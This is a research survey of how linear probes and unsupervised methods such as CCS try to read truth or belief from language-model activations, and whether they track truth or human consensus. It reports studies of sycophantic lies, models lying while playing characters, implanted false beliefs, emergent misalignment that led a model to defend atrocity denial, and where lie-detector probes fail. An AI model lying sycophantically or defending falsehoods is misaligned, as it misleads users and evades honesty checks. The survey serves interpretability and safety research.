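Estimating C clearly helps a network predict its training text, since people mostly write what they believe. Estimating B also helps somewhat, for example because writers who notice an error tend to correct it. A separate estimate of I would help only with text that depends on what people could find out, such as a historian's remark that a question will never be settled. For other text, an estimate of B would work just as well. So a model may have a general feature for C and another for B, and work out I from B only when a question requires it.

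A probe could match I even if the model never computed I. Suppose one direction in the activations has the value 1 when the model accepts p and 0 when it doesn't, and another has the value 1 when evidence about p survives and 0 when it doesn't. The sum of the two values minus 1.5 is positive only when both are 1, and a linear probe can compute this. With suitable labels, a researcher could therefore build an accurate probe for I from two features that the model represents separately.

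Developers could also try to train a model to estimate I. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method in which the model learns from oversight of varying quality and receives information about that quality. Developers then ask the trained model for the judgement of an "ideal" evaluator, in the hope of drawing on knowledge that no actual evaluator has. This comes close to training on I, but the training data contains only actual evaluators. A model could fit that data by learning how evaluators improve with more time and information, or by treating "ideal" as another name for the best evaluator in the data. In the second case, the model would repeat any mistakes that even the best evaluators made.

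### Searching without labels

Nobody has labels for I, or for facts that a model represents but people don't know, so methods that need no labels are attractive. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced one called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the idea that truth follows rules of logic that few other features in a model follow.

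CCS turns each yes-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records an activation for each text. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. The probe is linear with a sigmoid, and it gives the two texts the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. The loss for one question is:

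(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term favors confident answers because it is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.8 give 1.13. Training reduces the average loss over the questions. The probe's final answer to a question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

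The loss does not determine which side of the probe means "true". In their experiments, Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. They also describe a way to decide without labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. The side where this new statement falls is the "false" side.

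"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" interprets the second term of the loss as the law of excluded middle, the rule that every statement is either true or false. I breaks this rule wherever inquiry would accept neither a statement nor its denial. For the rain in 1412, B gives the statement 0.7 and its denial 0.3, with a loss of 0.09. I gives them 0.038 and 0.022, with a loss of about 0.88. CCS would therefore favour B over I on questions about lost evidence. But if only 20 in 1,000 questions are like this, they raise I's average loss by only about 0.016, and a dataset of questions with clear answers would contain none.

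### Any feature will do

CCS has a much more general problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any way of dividing questions into two groups can achieve the lowest possible loss:

1. Let h be 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, in any pattern at all. For example, h could be 1 when a question has an even number of words.
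2. Take a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h.
3. The first term of the loss is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0.
4. Either h or 1 − h is 0, so the second term is also 0.
5. The total loss is 0, and the probe's final answer is the average of h and h, which is h.

Such a probe outputs "yes" for every question with an even number of words, and its loss is as low as that of a probe whose output is correct for every question.

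Real probes do not output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers the numbers in between. Suppose a probe answers "yes" to a question by giving 0.8 and 0.1 to the two texts of a pair. Replacing each number by 1 minus itself gives 0.2 and 0.9, which changes the answer to "no". The first term of the loss stays at 0.01, since (0.8 − 0.9)² = (0.2 − 0.1)². Making this change for some questions and not others can turn the probe into any classifier without changing the first term. To keep the second term the same too, Farquhar and colleagues used a corrected version that rewards probabilities near 1 as much as those near 0. The original has an unintended bias towards low numbers, since a probe that gives every text the same number does best at 0.4 instead of 0.5.

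The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. A linear probe could answer according to the number of words only if the activations recorded whether "Yes" or "No" fits the word count, and it is not obvious why a network would compute that. In the same paper's experiments, however, CCS and similar methods often picked up whatever feature was most prominent, including a random word added to the end of the text.

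That obstacle does not arise for C, because recording whether an answer is the one people would give would help a network predict human writing. On questions with settled answers, C, I and B all obey the rule that exactly one of "Yes" and "No" is correct, so CCS has no basis for favouring any of them.

### How many truth-like features?

Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, accepted that it might find the wrong feature. In 2022 he guessed that the models of the time represented only roughly "what a human would say is true", and that much more capable models would also represent what they themselves took to be true. He conjectured that a model would consistently represent only a few such "truth-like" features. A feature for whether a person would accept an answer is often useful for predicting text, whereas one for whether Bill Gates would accept it is useful only when the text is about him.

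If there are only a few of these features, researchers could list them all by finding one direction with a low CCS loss, then another that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Burns expected that one to three bits of information would then be enough to pick out the model's own belief from among two to eight candidates. He thought even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would be manageable.

To separate the model's belief from human opinion, he proposed questions that only the model can answer, such as one about the transistor property that physicists have yet to discover. The feature for human opinion should give about 0.5, because people don't know the answer, while the model's belief should be close to 0 or 1.

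A critic replied that people are often confident and wrong. If thieves have fooled the camera in the SmartVault, a feature that tracks human opinion will mark "The diamond is there" as true with great confidence, so confidence does not show which feature tracks the model's own view. Burns answered that researchers can choose questions on which people plainly have no opinion. This seems right, but someone has to know that the model can answer a question that nobody else can.

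The plan works less well against I:

| Claim | C | I | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| A true claim about transistors that people have not yet discovered | No opinion | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| The diamond is in the vault, after a swap that the camera missed | Near 1 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| It rained at Mill Lane on 4 November 1412 | No opinion | Near 0, and near 0 for its denial | 0.7 |

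Burns's hard questions belong in the second row, where I and B agree, because inquiry would eventually discover the truths the model already represents. I and B differ only on questions like the last one. The difference hardly matters to somebody guarding a diamond, since a probe for I would detect the swap just as well as a probe for B. The probe for I would fail only for events that leave no trace, such as the loan of the diamond followed by a fire.

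Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a model would have only a few truth-like features. A model can better predict internet text if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and what follows from various superstitions. All these sets of beliefs would obey the rules of logic about as well as the model's own. Networks can also store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly.

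In a separate discussion of their results, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues add a harder case. A very capable model might represent an agent that knows almost everything the model knows but is wrong about the question at issue, because it is useful to work out what would follow if one were wrong. Such an agent need not be human, so questions that people cannot answer would not reveal it. An imagined community of ideal inquirers would be another example, since it would agree with the model about nearly everything and differ mainly in having no view where evidence is missing.

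They say they would change their minds if someone showed that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of agents it simulates. Without such evidence, a short list of candidates does not help much, because nobody can objectively tell whether the model's own belief is on it. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tried something close to Burns's plan by combining several predictors found without labels, but this only partly solved the problem of features that are more prominent than truth.

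### Three voters

CCS checks only one rule of logic, that a statement and its denial have opposite truth values. Stricter rules might exclude some of the candidates. Suppose three villagers vote on three claims: that the metalworks dumped waste near the well (p), that the waste contained arsenic (q), and that both are true (p and q).

| Voter | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
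| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Voters can each be consistent while the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". CCS would not detect this inconsistency, because the majority never accepts both a claim and its denial. A test that also checked conjunctions would detect it.

Idealized consensus would pass this test. People who had all come to accept p and q separately would also accept "p and q", since anyone who did not would still have a mistake to correct. A vote among people who still disagreed would not count as a consensus. So stricter consistency tests could exclude C without excluding I.

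The test works only on statements that divide opinion, so a dataset of uncontroversial statements is useless for it. If a share x of people accept p and a share y accept q, then at least x + y − 1 of them accept both. The majority can reject "p and q" only if that number is below a half, so x + y must be below 1.5. In the village, x and y are each two thirds and add up to 1.33. If 90 per cent of people accept each claim, at least 80 per cent accept both, so the majority cannot reject "p and q".

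The researcher also has to apply the test to probabilities, not verdicts. A model might give p and q a probability of 0.7 each and treat them as independent, so that "p and q" gets 0.49. If the researcher counts anything above 0.5 as acceptance, the model accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q", as the villagers did, even though its probabilities are coherent. Coherence requires the probability of "p and q" to be at least P(p) + P(q) − 1 and no higher than the smaller of P(p) and P(q). Here that range is 0.4 to 0.7, which includes 0.49.

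This rule excludes a feature that records the majority's verdict, because such a feature would score p and q each near 1 but "p and q" near 0. But a network might instead record the share of people who accept a claim. In the village, the shares are two thirds for p, two thirds for q and one third for "p and q", which the rule allows. Such shares always obey the laws of probability as long as each person is consistent. A simulation of one sensible person would also satisfy the rule.

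A researcher could use "or" statements to detect that a direction tracks idealized agreement (I) rather than truth. Inquirers would certainly accept "It rained on 4 November 1412 or it did not", but I gives the two halves probabilities of only 0.038 and 0.022. The probability of an "or" statement cannot exceed the sum of its parts' probabilities, here 0.06, so I breaks this rule by a wide margin. The test works only where the evidence is lost. Where inquiry is reliable, the two probabilities add up to almost 1 and I passes the test.

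Newer methods use stricter conditions than CCS, though not these ones. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) searches for a set of labels that meets two conditions. The labels must not contradict one another, for example by marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The model must also be able to predict each label from the others, which encourages the set to express a single concept. Labels that follow human opinion could easily meet the second condition, because someone who accepts one popular misconception is likely to accept others.

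The second condition also makes the method depend on which concepts are prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues tested this by defining the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than chance at finding this preference. If a model works out what inquiry would settle on only when a question requires it, this kind of search would probably not find I either.

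### Standards for a belief

People expect more of a belief than logical consistency. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a representation inside a model should count as a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is accuracy. A model's beliefs should be mostly true on questions where it ought to know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why it succeeds. Testing this requires claims whose truth nobody seriously disputes. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore exclude claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", even though people want to know what models make of them. They point out that, among the remaining claims, the true ones are also the ones the scientific community accepts. In the example of 1,000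 statements, an accuracy test would use the 940 on which all four targets agree.

They also suggest adding claims that a model could not reasonably be sure of, such as that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. These would be more useful for separating I from B. A model's credence should be about 0.5 for both "even" and "odd", while an estimate of I should be close to 0 for both, because nobody is ever likely to count the stars exactly. The researcher can check whether the two scores add up to 1 without knowing the answer.

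The second standard, coherence, covers the rules about "not", "and" and "or", and also requires different wordings of the same claim to get the same score, as with "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup". Herrmann and Levinstein argue that coherence cannot identify belief by itself, because too many other properties have it, such as being believed by most Westerners. The example of the three voters shows that this property can fail the coherence test when opinion is divided, but it passes on the uncontroversial claims that researchers usually use.

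Real models also aren't perfectly coherent, so small violations are hard to interpret. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence in models' representations and treats coherence as a matter of degree. A direction that occasionally breaks the rule for "and" might be an imperfectly coherent version of B or a fairly coherent version of C.

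The third standard, uniformity, requires the same method of reading the model to work across subjects. If a probe reads beliefs about cities correctly but not beliefs about numbers, nobody can trust it on a subject without labels. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that only some models have a consistent truth direction, depending on how capable they are.

A direction for I could track I equally well in every subject, yet someone who compared it only with the truth might conclude that it worked in some subjects and failed in others. Its scores would match the truth in chemistry, where inquiry works well, but would be close to 0 for both true and false claims about the unrecorded parts of history. For moral claims, though, a direction for I would be the right one to read if Habermas's later view is correct and moral rightness is a matter of idealized consensus.

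The last standard is use, which requires the model's output to depend on the representation. Researchers test this by intervening on the activations, as Ghosh did by removing truth directions. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push the activation for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation as a belief.

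The same kind of test could separate B from I, using two bets on the rain in 1412. One pays a dollar if it rained, and the other pays a dollar if historians ever establish that it rained. A model advising someone on what the bets are worth should value the first at 70 cents and the second at about 4 cents. If researchers push a direction and the model's value for the first bet falls to 20 cents, the direction affects B. If only the value of the second bet changes, the direction affects the model's estimate of what people will find out.

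For the arsenic in the well, the two bets are worth almost the same, and changing B should change the value of both. Lowering B from 0.7 to 0.2 lowers the probability that chemists would accept the claim from 0.689 to 0.204. A separate direction for I would again change only the value of the bet on what the chemists find. Unlike the consistency tests, this test does not require lost evidence, because it depends on what each direction controls and not on how it scores.

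Tests of behaviour alone are less informative. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines models in three settings: screening for kidney disease, games of Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. It concludes that attributing beliefs to highly capable models helps to predict what they will do. But people can establish the answer in all three, by running a further medical test, finishing the game or carrying out the experiment. A model that acted on predictions of what people would find out would therefore behave almost exactly like one that acted on estimates of what is true.

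## What probe experiments show about truth and agreement

In ordinary text, truth correlates with familiar wording, likely sentences and the opinions of reliable speakers. Researchers have tested whether truth probes track truth rather than any of these, or rather than beliefs that people held in the past. Probes have passed some of these tests and failed others. None of the tests used statements that experts today are wrong about, because nobody has a list of such statements.

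### Wording, likely text and the word "not"

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on sentences that compare two numbers and tested them on sentences about the meaning of Spanish words. With Llama-2 models of 13 and 70 billion parameters, the probes got 97 per cent of the Spanish sentences right. In *How High Is 0.6?*, a classifier given only the wording got 49 per cent on the same test. The probes must therefore have read something that the models had learned about numbers and Spanish.

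The probes did much worse on a test that looks easier. When they were trained on sentences like "seventy is larger than forty" and tested on sentences with "smaller than", the probe for the 13-billion-parameter model got 7 per cent right and the one for the 70-billion-parameter model got 55 per cent. The wording-only classifier got none right. A classifier can do well on "larger than" sentences by checking whether the first number is big, but the same check gives the wrong answer almost every time on "smaller than" sentences. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe seems to have relied on something similar.

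The word "not" causes the same kind of reversal. "Lima is not in Peru" is false even though the two place names are closely associated, which is why Marks and Tegmark used negated sentences to separate truth from likely text. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes of a kind others had proposed on affirmative sentences and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed, so they had learned to detect something other than truth.

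Bao and colleagues, in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that the models were the cause. They repeated the test on eight Llama models and six topics, including animals, inventors and chemical elements. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 means the probe does no better than chance, 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means a perfectly reversed one.

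The probes beat chance on none of the six topics with Llama-2-7B, four each with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B, and all six with the version of Llama-3.1-70B that Meta had trained to follow instructions. Beating chance is a weak test, but the trend suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently. To check that the probes were not creating the direction themselves, Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

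A probe's results also depend on which layer it reads. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sentences such as "The city of Boston is in the United States". From layer 8 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of this kind. But on negated sentences, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false sentence above nearly every true one. A probe that detected only whether a city and a country belong together would produce the same result.

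By the middle layers, a probe with the same training worked on both affirmative and negated sentences. Poulis and colleagues compared a direction that reverses with "not" with one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, compared with 9 per cent for the stable one. The two were equal at layer 12, and the stable direction accounted for more in later layers. A high score on affirmative sentences therefore doesn't show which direction a probe has found.

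These results rule out association and likely text as explanations for the best probes on capable models, but they don't rule out human opinion, because people who accept "Lima is in Peru" also reject "Lima is not in Peru".

### One speaker's mistakes

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and Belrose created a speaker whose opinions differ from the truth. Using 12 datasets, they fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrower set of examples) to make systematic errors when a text included the name "Bob" and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained probes on texts without the name and tested them on texts that included it.

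The best probes recovered 89 per cent of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 per cent when the test questions were harder than those in training. So a probe could usually recover the correct answer even when the model gave Bob's incorrect one. This is encouraging for eliciting latent knowledge, and it rules out the possibility that the probes were tracking the current speaker's opinion. But a probe that tracked what most people would say would have done just as well, because only Bob made these mistakes.

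In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct exam questions in science and mathematics, then asked them again with a note from a user who claimed to be an expert and named an answer. They counted it as a sycophantic lie when the model changed its answer to agree with the user. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements barely detected these lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

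Part of this failure may come from the definition. Someone who hears from a mathematician that the answer is A has some reason to change their mind, and the model may likewise have come to represent A as true. A probe that still classified A as false would then be wrong about the model. However, Ying and colleagues found that probes did better on the same models before chat training. When the probes' training data excluded ethical statements, AUROC was 0.74 before chat training and 0.62 after it. Chat training seems to have made the models' activations for sycophantic answers less similar to those for other falsehoods.

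In another of their tests, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true statement counted as the lie because the user expected a false one. A probe for truth should have scored near 0, and a probe for honesty towards the user near 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither. A probe trained on all the types of data did well on all of them, which shows that the activations contained the information needed to classify each type.

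von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Half the answers were correct, and the models gave the other half while playing one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther, a phrenologist or a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. A probe could have passed by noticing the instruction to play a character, so von Klinski and colleagues also placed both answers after the same instruction. Many probes failed, especially on this version.

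To find out why, they built three datasets in which truth and a rival point in opposite directions:

| Rival to truth | How the dataset separates it from truth |
|---|---|
| Likely text | Earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, which makes another false answer more likely |
| The character's belief | The prompt says that Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13, but does not tell the model to say so |
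| Obeying instructions | The prompt asks for square brackets, and only the wrong answer has them |

Each of the eight probes failed on at least one dataset. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on elementary facts and on answers that break an instruction. The new probe passed all three tests, although it was just as simple as the others. The earlier probes had failed because truth was correlated with the rival properties in their training data.

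*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the answer the instructions prescribed was always tied to the truth, so the data could not separate the two. Adding labelled examples that broke this link raised AUROC to 1.000 in the network's final layer. This remedy works for any rival to truth, if someone can supply statements on which the rival is wrong and label them correctly.

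### Falsehoods that people once believed

A truth probe might instead detect whether people have believed a statement. Past science can help separate the two, because it includes false claims that people once believed. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a truth probe for Llama 3.3 70B on 1,600 of Marks and Tegmark's statements, then applied it to claims chosen for 15 historical characters, including Darwin, Herodotus and a typical Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they used 120 false claims that the person would have believed and 120 false claims on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Since all the claims are false, the two sets differ mainly in whether people once accepted them.

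| Claims | Average score on the truth probe |
|---|---|
| True, and accepted at the time | +0.41 |
| False, but accepted at the time | −1.10 |
| False, and rejected at the time | −0.97 |

The claims in the middle row scored slightly lower than those in the last row, whereas they would have scored higher if the probe had responded to past acceptance. A second probe distinguished the two kinds of false claim with 95.2 per cent accuracy, so the model does represent the difference. But the second probe's direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003).

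The angle is weaker evidence than the scores. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity explains only 56 per cent of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset works on another. A version that weights directions by how much activations vary along them explains 98 per cent. Two directions can therefore be at right angles and still give related readings. Here the scores and the angle support the same conclusion, so it seems safe.

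This experiment separates truth from a consensus more clearly than any other published one, but a probe that tracked current expert opinion would produce the same results.

Testing a probe on misconceptions that are common now could show whether it tracks truth or popular opinion, but could not separate truth from expert opinion. Such tests are hard to design because the true answer usually denies something, as in "ostriches do not bury their heads in the sand", so a classifier could succeed by detecting denials. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes rewriting the false answers to contain two negations and a hedge while still asserting the myth. One rewritten answer states that ostriches never resist burying their heads. This removes the clue, but the sentences are so contorted that a probe might fail on them because the model processes them incorrectly.

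Other evidence comes from changing the model while the facts stay the same. Sturgeon and colleagues also examined models with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In Llama 3.3 70B, false claims that denied or praised historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and ordinary true ones average 1. When challenged, the model stood by false claims 56 per cent of the time.

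The fine-tuning did not change what happened in the Holocaust or what historians believe about it, so a direction firmly tied to either should have given the same readings as before. The readings shifted and the model defended the claims, which suggests that the direction reflects what the model, or the character it has adopted, accepts. It is also possible that the fine-tuning disturbed the model's estimate of what people believe.

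*Believe It or Not* (2025) comes close to carrying out Arai and Tsugawa's thought experiment about rainbow-coloured apples. The study fine-tuned models on false facts and used truth probes, among other tests, to measure how deeply the models believed them. According to Sturgeon and colleagues, the implanted facts can behave much like genuine knowledge, but they are brittle if they contradict basic knowledge of the world. Training on false text can therefore lead a model to accept falsehoods, though everything else it has learned limits how far this goes.

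Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest how a truth direction could arise from text. They trained a tiny one-layer network on data in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. The network first memorized individual facts. Much later, it learned to separate true statements from false ones, because this helped it predict what would come next. Experiments on full-size models supported the same pattern.

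This mechanism should reproduce mistakes that careful writers all share. Such a mistake appears in their books beside many true statements, so a network that sorts statements by which others they appear with will group it with the true ones. The toy network had no conflicting evidence to learn from, so its results can't show whether a large model would do better.

### Truth in fiction and ethics

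Ying and colleagues also tested whether the same direction works for different kinds of truth. They used Gemini 3 Pro to write about 1,200 statements each for definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences and facts within stories, then removed poor or ambiguous statements by hand. For ethics, they took 4,000 short descriptions of behaviour from an existing dataset, with labels based on what people generally recognize as right or wrong.

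Probes for each kind of statement had an AUROC above 0.95 on their own kind and also worked well on the others, even though the labels mean different things. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true in the story, but no event in the world matches it. The ethical labels record a consensus by design. On Habermas's later view, consensus is the right sort of standard for ethical claims, but it must be an idealized consensus, and the labels record an actual one.

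A direction that separates true from false sentences about both Frodo's journey and the boiling point of water probably doesn't represent correspondence with physical facts. It seems more likely to represent whether a sentence is accepted in a given context, as a deflationist would expect. However, a direction that represents what people would agree to would give the same results. These results also don't refute the correspondence theory, which is about what truth is and does not predict how a network will sort sentences about Frodo.

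Ying and colleagues found truth directions that worked on every dataset. After removing these from the model's activations, they still found others that worked well on one kind of truth but hardly better than chance on the rest. They conclude that truth directions lie on a spectrum from general to specific, which would explain why some researchers report a universal direction and others report that probes fail outside the subject they were trained on.

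They also pushed the activations of a smaller Llama model along these directions while it answered factual questions. Pushing along a narrow direction raised the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong answer's by about 5 per cent on average, while pushing along the general direction lowered it by about 7 per cent. These effects are small, and they resemble Ghosh's result that removing truth directions hardly changes what a model says. The direction that detects truth most widely is a poor candidate for a belief if beliefs have to influence behaviour.

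### Labels that experts accept

The experiments exclude different rivals, but the statements that they call true have something in common:

| Experiment | Who or what supplied the labels | Rival to truth |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | A place-name database, a vocabulary list, arithmetic and human raters | Wording and likely text |
| Bao and colleagues | The makers of earlier datasets | Association that ignores "not" |
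| Mallen and Belrose | Standard answers, with rules for Bob's errors | One speaker's opinion |
| Ying and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, an ethics dataset and, for sycophancy, the model's own first answer | The user's opinion or expectation |
| von Klinski and colleagues | A drafting model and a judging model, with a check by one of the researchers | A character's belief, likely text and obedience |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, with later audits | Past consensus |

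The experiments label a statement "true" if informed people now accept it, except in the sycophancy test, where the label comes from the model's first answer, and the stories, where it comes from the book or film. When informed people are right, truth and expert opinion give the same labels, so even a perfect score can't show which of the two the probe detects.

The problem comes from the choice of statements, so better probes and larger models would not help. Researchers leave out disputed claims, on which experts are most likely to be wrong. Von Klinski and colleagues also discarded questions that the models got wrong when they were not playing a character. This makes sense for a study of lying, but it means that truth, expert opinion and the model's own view match on every remaining question.

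Bao and colleagues accept that their probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts. Even on accepted facts, their probe was far from perfect. When they had Llama-3.1-8B answer trivia questions and kept only the answers that the probe marked as true, accuracy rose from 55 to 64 per cent. Out of 1,000 answers, the probe would accept about 514 of the 553 right ones and 288 of the 447 wrong ones, which is nearly two thirds of the mistakes.

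Arithmetic is a partial exception to the problem with labels. A computer can label "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" as true even though probably nobody has had an opinion about it. Poulis and colleagues tested sums like this and claims about how many of five listed cities are in Germany. Their probes did badly on both. A probe trained on sums with two operations had an AUROC of about 0.65 on sums with three. On the city lists, performance dropped once a list contained three cities.

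The probes were weakest where there was a correct answer but no recorded opinion. A sceptic could conclude that truth directions only register what people have already written down. But the models had at most about 9 billion parameters and may have been unable to finish the calculation while reading the sentence, in which case their own credence would be uninformative too.

A better test would use sums that nobody has written down and that a stronger model can do without writing out the steps. If a probe still worked on them, that would rule out the possibility that it only tracks recorded opinion, though it might still track what people would say after doing the sums themselves.

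### Questions settled later

A model's training data can't contain the settled opinion on a question that was still open when the data ended. Suppose later events show that experts had leaned the wrong way on 40 such questions. On those 40, a probe that tracked expert opinion would get none right, and random guessing would get about 20 right. A probe that got 32 right would be tracking something better than expert opinion. A score near 0 would be harder to interpret, because the model might have considered the evidence and made the same mistake as the experts.

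Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) came closest to this test in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They trained probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model built to forecast news events, to predict whether its forecasts would be right. Another language model labelled each forecast as right or wrong by comparing it with the actual outcome.

The probe separated right forecasts from wrong ones no better than the model's stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758. But its probabilities were closer to the actual success rates, differing from them by an average of 4.4 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for the stated confidence. On another model, GLM-4.5-Air, the probe was also better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.783 against 0.691.

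With these labels, the probe can't be repeating a settled answer from the training data. But the prompts included news articles, and the model was right 86 to 94 per cent of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, compared with 26 to 33 per cent when they did not. The probe may partly have detected whether the articles contained a good candidate answer. Sarfati and colleagues did not isolate the questions that expert forecasters got wrong, so their results don't show whether the probe ever did better than informed opinion.

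If the questions from before the end of the training data are easy and the ones from after it are impossible, a probe can appear to detect correct answers when it only detects dates. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) addresses this by adding obscure earlier questions that the model also gets wrong. It also compares each probe with a classifier that uses only features of the question, such as its year and length.

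Models trained only on old texts would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could train a probe on simple facts that people accepted both then and now, then apply it to statements about continental drift in a model whose training data ends in 1930. Several models trained only on old texts exist. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) mentions one with 7.2 billion parameters trained on English texts from 1700 to 1913. Nobody appears to have published a truth-probe study of any of them.

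An experiment that trains a model only on old texts has to keep later knowledge out of them. Liu set out to train a model on Chinese books written before 1840. In the first attempt, the dating method mistook the surname of a writer who died in 1929 for the name of a sixth-century dynasty, and the model could continue a list of emperors' reigns past 1850. After a thorough cleaning, the collection still contained at least four books that seem to date from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. A few such notes could be enough for a model to learn which side won a scientific dispute.

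Size could also be a problem. Liu's model has just under a billion parameters, and Bao and colleagues found no consistent truth direction in a model with seven billion. If a probe failed on such a small model, the reason might be that the model has no truth direction.

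## Procedures meant to compute idealized human judgement

Some researchers have designed procedures that would take judgements people can make now and produce or approximate the verdict of an ideal inquiry or discussion. Two of the procedures below are only proposals, and researchers have tried the others on people.

| Procedure | What goes in | What it computes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
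| Chain of delegates | One person's choice of whom to trust | Each delegate's choice of the next, as an AI predicts it | A verdict on a plan |
| Perfect inference | Human beliefs and a record of a predictor's computation | The probabilities that follow from both | An answer about the vault |
| Debate | A question and two AI debaters | A judge's verdict on their arguments | An answer, or a reward for training |
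| Habermas Machine | The written opinions of a small group | The statement that the members would rank highest | A group statement |

### A chain of delegates

In an appendix on "indirect normativity", Christiano and colleagues describe how an AI that honestly answers simple factual questions could also act on what people ultimately want. Suppose a woman's AI has to choose between plans whose effects will last for centuries. She can't evaluate those effects, which may involve concepts nobody has yet. But she can compare possible versions of herself tomorrow, and she might put more trust in one who has eaten than in one who has missed a meal.

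1. From all the futures that the AI is considering, she picks the person whose decisions she would trust most, H₁. This will usually be herself a day later, but she can choose somebody wiser.
2. H₁ picks H₂ from the same futures. Since H₁ does not exist yet, the AI predicts the choice.
3. The AI repeats this many times, until it reaches a final delegate.
4. It carries out the plan that it predicts the final delegate would like best.

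The final delegate's opinion is an idealized judgement because the woman would reach it by growing wiser in steps that she or her delegates approve of. Christiano and colleagues use this judgement only to settle questions of value. Everyone in the chain relies on an honest reporter for facts, such as whether a delegate has really eaten or is an actor pretending to be well. The chain therefore can't start without a solution to ELK. If the delegates had to decide for themselves whether the diamond was in the vault, one who believed a doctored video could pass the mistake on to all the others.

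Habermas's later view similarly separates facts from values, but it requires people to actually discuss moral questions, whereas in this procedure an AI only predicts what one person's successors would think.

Christiano and colleagues worry that small errors could accumulate until the process goes "off the rails". Suppose each choice has a one in a thousand chance of introducing a mistake that no later delegate notices. The chance of avoiding any such mistake is then about 37 per cent after 1,000 choices (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and below 3 per cent after ten years of daily choices. They reply that ordinary life carries the same risk, since people always leave decisions to their future selves, like a "bucket brigade". This is a fair answer to the objection that the AI makes matters worse, but it gives no reason to think that the final delegate would be right. An experiment might expose an old scientific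 mistake about arsenic, but it is less clear what would expose a gradual corruption of someone's values.

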